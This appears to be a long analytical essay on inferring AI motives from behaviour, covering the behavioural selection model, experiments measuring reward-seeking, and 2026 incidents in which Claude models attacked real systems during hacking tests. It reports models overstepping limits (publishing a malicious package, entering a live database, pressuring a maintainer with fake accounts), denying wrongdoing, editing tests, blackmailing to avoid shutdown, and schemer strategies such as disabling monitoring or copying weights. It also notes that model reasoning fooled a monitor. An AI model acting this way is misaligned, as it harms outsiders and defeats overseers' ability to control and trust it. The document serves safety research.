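People who saw only the conversations had some reason to think the model liked goblins, since it mentioned them when nobody had asked and the topic was unrelated. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. A commenter quoted in the forum post wrote that the model "might just really like goblins", and The Decoder and Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) called the habit an obsession.

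But a model with a verbal habit would produce the same conversations. Finding the reward doesn't decide between the two explanations either, because selection can produce both habits and likings, such as the human taste for sugar. Telling them apart takes an experiment, as it did with the maze agent that headed for red objects.

One test would be to offer the model a choice between two equally difficult tasks, only one of which involves goblins, and vary which task comes first. Another would be a text game in which reaching the goblins takes a detour. A model that liked goblins should choose their task more often and take the detour, and should find a new route if the game moved them. A model with only a verbal habit would have no reason to do any of this, though it might still describe a software bug as a goblin. Banning the word "goblin" would be a weaker test, because the Nerdy reward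 had also favoured "gremlin", so a model with only a verbal habit could switch to that word and appear to be getting round the ban.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reports small tests in which five GPT models were each asked every question ten times. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. When asked for a favourite word that starts with *g* and ends with *n*, it chose "garden" nine times and never chose "goblin", while the older GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times. GPT-5.5 called goblins bad in all ten answers without a system prompt and good in all ten with the Codex prompt, which included an instruction not to talk about them.

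These results are weak evidence against a stable liking for goblins in GPT-5.5. The model did not mention them when given an easy opportunity, but the samples were small and a one-word answer may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in a long conversation. The author expected a habit caused by training on human feedback to show up in these answers, so also took the results as evidence against that cause, but added a correction after OpenAI published its findings. The reward had favoured creature words in playful explanations, so the habit could be strong there and still be absent from one-word answers.

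## A coding agent trained on rewards: several motives for the same record

A liking for goblins and a verbal habit predict different choices when a model can pick its own task. Motives are harder to tell apart when each gives a system a good reason to do exactly what training rewards. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) examines this problem through the example of a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs.

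On each training task, the agent's reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that rates answers. Suppose 5 tests in every 100 are faulty, so that correct code fails them. An agent that only writes correct code passes 95, while one that also spots the faulty tests and produces whatever output they accept passes all 100. Training therefore favours the second agent. Quite different motives could lead an agent to behave this way.

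### From an action to influence after training

In the behavioural selection model, many computations inside an agent produce its decisions, and each gains or loses influence in training according to the behaviour it causes. A motive is a computation that favours actions the agent expects to lead to a particular outcome. The term only summarises the agent's choices and does not imply that the network has separate parts for beliefs and motives.

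Mallen and Shlegeris link motives to training with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In simplified form it is:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after training → later outcomes

Reward increases a motive's influence because reinforcement learning strengthens the computations behind highly rewarded actions. To estimate how strongly training favours a motive, we find the motive's target on the graph and ask whether an agent that competently pursued that target would also increase the motive's influence.

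Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an agent aims for a high number in the log file that records its rewards. If it can edit the file, it will, and the reward used in training will stay the same. If it can't, its best option is to pass the tests, and training will strengthen the motive.

### Three motives and what they would do after training

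An agent might aim at reward itself. This reward-seeker passes faulty tests because passing them counts towards its score. Its behaviour after training is less clear. If developers keep training the agent while customers use it, it will keep earning reward. If they don't, Mallen and Shlegeris think it would probably act as though it might still be in training. They consider such agents relatively controllable, but do not rule out that a powerful one could be dangerous.

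A schemer aims at a later outcome, such as long-term power, that it can reach only if it keeps its influence. It passes faulty tests because training would weaken its motive if it scored badly. Once in use, it might disable monitoring, steer the training of later models or copy its weights to a computer outside the developers' control. Power helps with almost any long-term goal, so an observer can partly predict a schemer's behaviour without knowing its goal.

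A bundle of narrow drives, which the post calls a kludge, can earn the same reward. One drive might be to make tests pass, even faulty ones, and another to write explanations that the reward model rates highly. Neither drive refers to reward, but together they cover everything that contributes to it. After training, this agent might still force tests to pass in customers' projects, but it would have no general aim to pursue by new means. Other bundles could be far more dangerous, so the hypothesis predicts little until someone specifies the drives.

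An agent with the motive its developers intended, such as writing code that does what the user asked, loses reward on every faulty test. That motive could still survive training, because real training stops well short of the best possible score.

### Turner's thesis about reward

Alex Turner, who doubts that AlphaZero aims at its reward, argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target. On this view, reward "chisels" patterns of computation into a network by strengthening whatever led to rewarded actions in similar circumstances. For example, a cleaning robot might acquire a computation that makes it grab rubbish whenever it sees some in the middle of its view, even if it doesn't represent reward.

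The behavioural selection model includes this mechanism, and a bundle of drives is the result closest to Turner's picture. But Mallen and Shlegeris argue that the same mechanism can also produce reward-seekers. When training introduces an unfamiliar kind of task, the agent has no narrow drive suited to it. If the agent can still work out what would earn reward, acting on that knowledge earns it reward, and training strengthens the more general motive of seeking reward. The argument is weaker if developers use only a few kinds of reward, because one drive for each would then be enough.

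It also requires an agent that knows something about its training. AlphaZero has no concept of being trained, whereas a language model can learn from its training text how developers reward models. Turner's thesis is therefore most secure for simple systems and needs testing for language models.

### Why a good record leaves the odds unchanged

Each hypothesis about an agent's motives predicts its training record equally well, so the record can't help an observer choose between them. Evidence that ancestral humans ate sweet food has the same weakness. Suppose an observer starts with probabilities of 20% that the agent is a reward-seeker, 10% that it is a schemer and 70% that it has a bundle of drives, and that what the agent does on each training task has a probability of 90% under each hypothesis. After 1,000 tasks, the observer's probabilities are still 20%, 10% and 70%.

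The observer needs a situation where the motives predict different acts. One possibility is what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer the agent a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will respond by retraining it, while a schemer should refuse, to protect its chance of being put to use. If the probabilities of accepting are 90% for the reward-seeker, 10% for the schemer and 30% for the bundle, Bayes' rule gives the last two columns of the table.

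| Motive | Before the record | After 1,000 training tasks | If the agent then accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 20% | 20% | 45% | 3.3% |
| A later outcome | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 15% |
| A bundle of drives | 70% | 70% | 52.5% | 81.7% |

A refusal nearly rules out the reward-seeker but makes the schemer more likely. An agent with the intended motive would also refuse, so this test cannot distinguish it from a schemer. Developers who deploy only agents that refuse will filter out reward-seekers but may let competent schemers through. Repeating the offer may provide little new evidence, since an agent that recognised the trap once will probably recognise it again.

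Behaviour can also leave it unclear whether an agent has the wrong motive or a false belief. Suppose training penalises a well-meaning agent for failing a faulty test. The agent might acquire a drive to pass tests by any means, or it might come to believe that the developers want it to hard-code the expected answer. To find out which, the developers could convince it that they don't want hard-coded answers and see whether it stops.

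### What supplies the prior probabilities

The training record may not favour any of the motives, so much depends on their prior probabilities. These come partly from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict text. Many models probably finish training on rewards without trying some of the tricks that would have earned more reward, so they stay closer to what they learned from text.

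In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that pretraining matters. They studied why Anthropic's Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and continued it by acting as its pretraining text suggested an AI would. They then trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% without any change to the rewards.

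Simplicity may favour a single general motive, if a network can represent it with fewer weights than a long list of drives. Speed favours the list, because a model with a narrow drive can act on it directly. A reward-seeker has to reason from wanting reward to doing the task, and a schemer has to reason first from its long-term goal to the need for reward. A reader of the post pointed out that some effects of speed should be counted as part of selection. If developers penalise long answers, for example, slow reasoning loses reward. By contrast, a network's fixed number of layers limits its reasoning whatever the reward.

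Another argument for expecting scheming is that very many long-term goals would give an agent a reason to scheme, while only a few goals amount to seeking reward. But a million such goals are together no more likely than one reward-seeking goal if each is a million times less likely to arise. Another reader objected that counting goals is invalid unless it accounts for which goals neural networks tend to learn. The objection is sound, because many goals that we can list separately may correspond to very few settings of the weights.

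If a schemer spends all of training earning reward and never gets to act on its long-term goal, the computations behind that goal may fade from disuse, leaving a reward-seeker. Nobody knows how to combine these considerations into reliable estimates, which is a good reason to look for tests that distinguish the motives.

### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI devised such a test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs.

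The team trained models further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described what the grader and another party preferred. The documents did not describe models acting on these preferences, because the trained models might simply have imitated that behaviour. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 did so and wrote code in the style that users preferred.

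For each comparison, the researchers made two copies of a model. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones, and the other learned the reverse. If *R*₁ is how often the first copy uses single quotation marks and *R*₂ is how often the second does, the measure is

Δ = log[*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)] − log[*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)]

A positive value means the model tends to side with the grader. The second party is necessary because models often assume that different authorities agree. In early experiments that described only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

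To check the method, the team trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure correctly identified whom the model was trained to please in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which on average leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

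They then tested four checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader on matters of style grew during the run. The results of comparisons between the other authorities changed much less.

In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

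| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents, so the big change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The pattern was similar on a task that tempted the model to falsify reports.

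The researchers change, outside the task, what the model has learned and then see whether its behaviour adjusts, much like spoiling a rat's food away from the lever. But rats in several experiments adjusted less after more training, while o3 adjusted more.

This test also made the agent choose between reward and task, a choice AlphaZero never faces. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise about 91% of the time and sacrificed the task to do so. Some of this restraint may come from training on so many documents about honesty, which also made the early checkpoint break fewer promises whichever belief it held. Even so, the result counts against Turner's 2024 remark that nobody had yet trained an AI system to seek reward intentionally. It does not refute the 2022 thesis, under which some systems might come to do so.

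Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one comparison of coding styles, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow drive to edit tests would not explain the change.

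The method does not distinguish reward-seekers from schemers, since both follow the grader as long as the grader matters to them. The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in other ways. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the team had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably.

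### Why varied training might produce reward-seekers

The forum post *Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument about unfamiliar tasks into a mathematical model. On one kind of task, an agent's average reward is

*p* *r* + (1 − *p*) *h*

where *p* is the probability that it reasons about reward, *r* is its average reward when it does, and *h* is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. The pressure to increase the log odds of reasoning about reward is the slope of this expression,

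*p*(1 − *p*)(*r* − *h*)

Suppose reasoning about reward gives an advantage of 0.2 but happens only once in 1,000 attempts. The pressure is then about 0.0002, compared with 0.05 if the reasoning happened half the time. While the pressure is this weak, the specific skills have time to improve. If they catch up, the advantage and the pressure both disappear.

Training on many kinds of task can change the outcome. If learning to reason about reward on one kind of task carries over fully to all the others, 250 kinds exert a combined pressure of about 0.05 towards that reasoning from the start. Skills that don't carry over don't benefit from this combined pressure. In the post's simulations, the rarer the reasoning is at first, the more kinds of task it needs to take over.

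This result assumes that reasoning about reward helps from the start and carries over to new tasks at least as well as specific skills. One reader noted that the model leaves out the extra computation this reasoning takes, and that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, though it is not a form of reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* does not include measurements of real language models, but proposes making them on small ones in which researchers can control these quantities. The o3 results are compatible with this result but do not test it, because they compare amounts of training rather than how varied the training was.

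### Training on reasons

To improve Claude's behaviour, Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled their tests. In each example, an AI had a goal and declined an unethical way to achieve it. The rate of misbehaviour, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in the training examples also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

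In another set of examples, less like the tests, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, as much as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like examples with reasons. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader set of tests. A narrow drive to refuse in scenarios like the tests cannot explain this, because the advice contained no such scenarios.

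The content of the advice mattered. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%. But the rewriting could have improved the recommended actions as well as the reasons for them, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the reasons.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on examples that resembled tests. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those examples. Training a model on a test makes the test less informative, because any motive that survives the training would lead the model to pass.

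Lindsey (2026), from the same company, is less encouraging. *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. In experiments on older models, training on reasons generalized better than training on test-like cases, but it may still not generalize well enough. Kutasov's team also warns that its methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if the model's rewards encouraged cheating.

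Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Written reasoning may therefore become a less complete guide to motives, which is one reason the team is working on ways to monitor activations directly.

### Reflection and the order of training

When LessWrong featured the post on behavioural selection, Oliver Habryka objected that it leaves out reflection, which he expects to be a major influence on the motives of powerful AI systems. An agent with several drives might notice that they conflict and settle on a single principle to resolve the conflict. It could then act on that principle in ways that training had never rewarded or punished.

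Strong path dependence is another problem for the model. Suppose an agent is penalised early on for a crude way of cheating and never tries anything similar again, although a subtler version would have earned more reward. The causal graph would wrongly predict that the agent cheats, because the graph includes what a motive earns but not the order in which the agent tried things. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses a simulation to show that the strategies an agent explores first can determine what it finally learns. Mallen and Shlegeris find such path dependence somewhat plausible and accept that it would make their model much less useful. The maze agents kept some of their early preferences, but the order of training mattered mainly when their goals overlapped, so these results only partly support the objection.

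In a May 2026 clarification, Mallen agreed that reflection might be the main cause of AI motives. He also gave more weight to culture, which shapes many human motives that natural selection did not directly produce. AI systems that share memories and learn during use might similarly acquire motives from one another after training.

Mallen still thought it important to distinguish the motives behind identical behaviour. If an agent cheats on tests because it seeks reward in general, a more capable agent with the same motive could look for entirely new ways to get reward. If it cheats because of a narrow drive that training happened to strengthen, it is much less likely to do so. Developers who saw only the cheating would not know which motive the agent had.

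## Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package: inferring motive from a transcript

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to judge its own models' motives from records of their actions. Several Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The worst case in Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (September 2026) involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful software package on the real internet while repeatedly writing that the internet was simulated. Anthropic at first accepted that the model believed this, then withdrew the conclusion.

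The exercise was a capture-the-flag task, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and the model found it after about 30 actions. The model had read that one of the company's employees regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered the package's name on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious package under that name.

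The model took more than 1,000 actions to get an account. Fifteen outside computers then installed the package. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked a login, and the model used it to enter that company's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

On 30 July, Anthropic described the case as closer to an operational failure, since the model seemed to have attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the exercise. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements. Such statements can also mislead automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it saw only messages, actions and their results, but only about 1% when it could also read the model's reasoning.

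### Three readings of the transcript

The model may have aimed to finish the task whatever the consequences, and used the talk of simulation as an excuse. It may have had a trained habit of continuing whatever it had started. Or biased reasoning may have led it to sincerely believe that the internet was simulated. All three readings fit the transcript, just as the coding agent's possible motives all fitted the same training.

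The habit must be more complex than an overtrained rat's, because Mythos 5 changed its approach whenever something failed. It tried many email providers, then looked for a phone number, then for money to pay for one. Publishing the package was therefore a goal in the behavioural sense. A habit could still explain why the model, once committed to a plan, kept looking for the next step without reconsidering the plan. What would stop the model would then depend on which reading is correct.

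| Reading | Hints that the target is real | A plain statement that it is real | A reminder of which targets are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing at any cost | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on |
| Habit of carrying on | Carries on | May pause, then resume | May pause, then resume |
| Biased belief | Explains them away and carries on | Stops | Stops only if it accepts that its target is not allowed |

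### How the model read the evidence

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly read them that way in only three cases, or about 1%. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

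The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but the gap between 79% and 1% overstates its bias. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original model was working on something else. They also had not read the prompt that gave the original model good reason to expect a simulation.

Enough contrary evidence can outweigh even a good reason to expect something. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each result it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent results would bring the odds to about even, and twenty would bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet. The results in the transcript were not independent, because a good enough replica of the internet would explain many of them at once. But there were hundreds of them, and the model never systematically tested whether such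 a replica existed.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to publish the package, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. That figure fell to about 15% over roughly the next 180 actions and was near zero by the time the model published the package, even though signs that the internet was real had kept accumulating. The model's belief that it was in a simulation seems to have strengthened after the decision that belief was supposed to justify, which counts against the idea that an honest mistake led the model to choose the plan.

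These answers are an uncertain guide to what the model believed, because they depended on how Anthropic asked. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary questioning and 27% when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. When it conceded some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in 7%.

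Tools that translate a model's activations into text added a little evidence of hidden doubt. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tools translated its activations as a sign that the environment was real. The translations are sometimes made up, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

### Editing the transcript

More informative tests used resampling, which means rerunning the model from a point in the recorded transcript, often after editing the text before that point. Outcome devaluation experiments with rats use the same logic.

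When the model was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real, such as genuine security certificates. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed near 45%. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real index or a very complete simulation, and went ahead anyway.

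This looks like indifference to whether the target was real, but it could also be the behaviour of a model that would stop only if it were nearly certain the target was real. A target "might be real" even when the probability is small. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when asked why it was proceeding. Going ahead at those odds is reckless when strangers may be harmed, but it does not show that the model would attack a target it knew to be real.

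Anthropic tested this by adding a line to a tool's output that identified the host as live on the public internet and not a replica. With that line added, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

This result is strong evidence against a goal of finishing whatever the consequences, since the model gave up the route it had been working on. A habit of carrying on does not predict such a complete change either. The biased-belief reading fits best, because the model changed course once the evidence could no longer be reinterpreted. But its search for a simulated alternative suggests that it still had the goal of finishing the task.

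Another edit added a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without this message, but it stopped immediately 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it read. That rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, and to 40% after three turns.

A model determined to finish at any cost should have ignored the message however recent it was. Biased belief explains why the model might misjudge what was in scope, but not why a few turns would matter so much. The habit of carrying on fits the decline best, and Anthropic calls it a momentum effect. This explanation is not certain, because an edited transcript still contains the model's earlier harmful actions, and the model may partly be continuing that pattern. The plain statement about the live host might also have less effect after a few turns.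 Moving that line further back in the transcript would test this.

A model that aimed only to finish the task would have no need to conclude that its targets were simulated, but that excuse would be useful to a model that training had also made unwilling to attack targets it knows are real. The tests fit a goal of finishing the task, a real but weak restraint against harming outsiders, and biased reasoning that usually kept the restraint from applying. Once the model had started on a course of action, it was less likely to reconsider.

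### Other models in similar incidents

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during another of these exercises, apparently for a different reason. Its reasoning described the company as real but assumed that the organisers had arranged permission, because the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic's edits support this account. Adding further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model interacted with the company's system, from 69% to 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. A similar attack had rested on a different false belief, and the tests distinguished the two beliefs because the behaviour responded to different corrections.

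Some models also tried to give up. An unreleased research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, attacked outside systems after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic reran that transcript with instructions that let the model end an impossible task without penalty, the model always ended the task within four turns of finding the target gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault had disabled the command it used, and it still broke into an outsider's computer. If these models had aimed to finish no matter what, they would not have tried to quit. Mythos 5 may differ, but giving it the same permission to end the task would be a good way to find out.

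### The UK institute's replays

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. This time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

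iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the model as concluding, correctly, that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably "genuinely real". The model still treated the people there as part of the exercise. When another user flagged its code as malicious, it denied wrongdoing and replaced the code with a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed a mistake. Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents.

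In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers edited the summary that Mythos 5 had written just before submitting the code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns and separately asked it what it thought of the attack.

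With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as completed steps. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

The model mostly obeyed a direct prohibition, but the facts that should have made the prohibition unnecessary had no visible effect. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's test, in which a single factual line stopped the original plan. Placement may explain the difference. Anthropic's line was in the newest output, whereas the institute's clarifications were spread through a long summary that still listed the next steps of the attack. If placement is the reason, a plan in the model's own notes can lead it to continue an attack, much as its recent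 actions can.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depends partly on how the question is worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the clear mismatches were in Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks.

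The team also examined the model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file is no evidence that the maintainer is a bot. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments of this kind than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the attack was acceptable.

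That pattern suggests motivated reasoning, but the maintainer was human, so bad arguments were always more likely to favour the conclusion that he or she was simulated. A stronger test would use a task that the model could finish only by concluding that a simulated person was real. The invalid arguments should then favour that conclusion if convenience drives the bias, but not if the model has just learned to expect simulations.

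In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and none of the other six models exceeded 8%. When Mythos 5 held back, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, such as failing to get an account, whereas Claude Opus 5's was mostly about harm or scope. Restraint that depends on practical obstacles is not very reassuring, because a more capable model would face fewer of them.

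The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. The improvement could therefore reflect better motives, better recognition of tests or both. GPT-6 Astra's result has a different problem, since the model correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

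### The search for a cause in training

Ordinary testing had given little warning. Before release, Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, a situation the earlier tests had not covered. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs and Opus 4.8 in 39%.

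Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Milder forms occurred in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. In many of them, the model noticed a rule and then argued that breaking it was acceptable because the tests would not check for it. If reward had been steadily strengthening the habit, these rates should have risen.

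The model excused its actions by claiming that nothing was real in about 0.025% of episodes. Most of these were computer tasks in which a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable, and the model guessed passwords or invented data instead. The websites in these tasks were in fact simulated, so the model had little reason to learn during training when the assumption would be false. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. That tendency would be a trace of selection, but the explanation remains unproven because the excuse was rare and became rarer during training.

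Comparing versions of the model gives firmer evidence. Anthropic had prepared some training tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the released Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, a decision it now calls a mistake. Later it took a copy from midway through training and trained it further on a broader set of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the midway copy averaged about 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the copy trained on the extra tasks 2.8.

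Different selection would therefore have produced less bias, but whether the bias is a trace of selection or a means to the model's goal depends on which goal the observer has inferred. A model that aims to solve the exercise within its rules has no reason to misread evidence about outsiders, but a model that aims to finish despite a restraint would have a reason, because misreading the evidence could help it get past the restraint.

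Training can make such attacks more likely. Earlier that summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack and tested it on a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to game its rewards. The variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while the eight production models, including Mythos 5, never did. The experiment does not explain the PyPI incident, since Mythos 5, the model responsible for it, did not attack here.

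Capability alone is not a promising explanation either. UK AISI found no clear relation between how capable models were and how often they tried to cheat in its cyber tests, and it attributes much of the difference between models to the details of their training.

### Do sandboxes select for finishing the task?

A more general explanation is that models spend much of their training in sandboxes, isolated environments that reward little besides completing a task. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses this with a model of evolution in which copies of an agent repeatedly choose between a task action, which gets the job done, and a conduct action, which respects a rule. In each generation, the environment rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Copies that chose it reproduce, and the others disappear.

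Suppose the environment rewards the task action in 80% of generations. If a share *q* of the copies takes the task action and each successful copy leaves *m* offspring, the average logarithmic growth per generation is

log *m* + 0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*)

Growth is largest when *q* = 0.8, where the population changes by an average factor of about 0.61*m* per generation, compared with 0.53*m* when *q* = 0.95. When *q* = 1, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. In a sandbox that always rewards the task action, growth is log *m* + log *q*, so *q* = 1 is best. Selection in that sandbox removes any tendency to put conduct first, and the loss goes unnoticed until the agent enters an environment where conduct matters.

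Brennan and colleagues propose that agents learn the right balance between conduct and the task from environments where people reward both, a process they call socialisation. Later sandbox training can undo it. For example, suppose an agent chooses each action in proportion to its past rewards, starting with one imaginary reward for each. After 80 rewards for conduct and 20 for the task, it takes the task action with probability 21/102, or about 21%. Another 30 task rewards in a sandbox raise this to 39%, and 60 to 50%. With ten times as much earlier experience, reaching 50% would take 600 sandbox rewards. Violations become more common well before the agent's usual choice changes, and an agent with a limited memory changes sooner.

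The mathematics depends on all copies facing the same rewarded action and on failure eliminating a copy completely. Usually, neither condition holds in reinforcement learning on a language model. The paper also tests small neural networks, but it does not claim that the same mechanism governs deployed language models.

Anthropic's figures support the socialisation half of the argument better than the selection half. Adding tasks that rewarded stopping reduced biased reasoning, as socialisation would suggest. But the released Mythos 5, which was trained without the extra tasks, also became less biased after the midway point, whereas a simple account of sandbox selection would predict more bias. Its training may have rewarded good conduct in other ways, and biased reasoning is not the same as always choosing the task. A more direct test would be to continue training several copies of one model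 with different shares of tasks that reward stopping, then count how often each copy stops when an unfamiliar task has no permitted solution.

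## What mathematics says about reading goals off behaviour

Anthropic could not infer Mythos 5's motives from a transcript alone, and a longer transcript might not have helped. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have asked how much an observer could learn about an agent's goals from unlimited records of its behaviour. They start with a policy and look for a reward that would explain it, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for a policy that earns it.

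Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give machines rewards that would make them behave well. They also thought that a reward often describes behaviour more compactly than a policy does. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell already knew that many rewards can fit the same policy.

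### Many rewards for one policy

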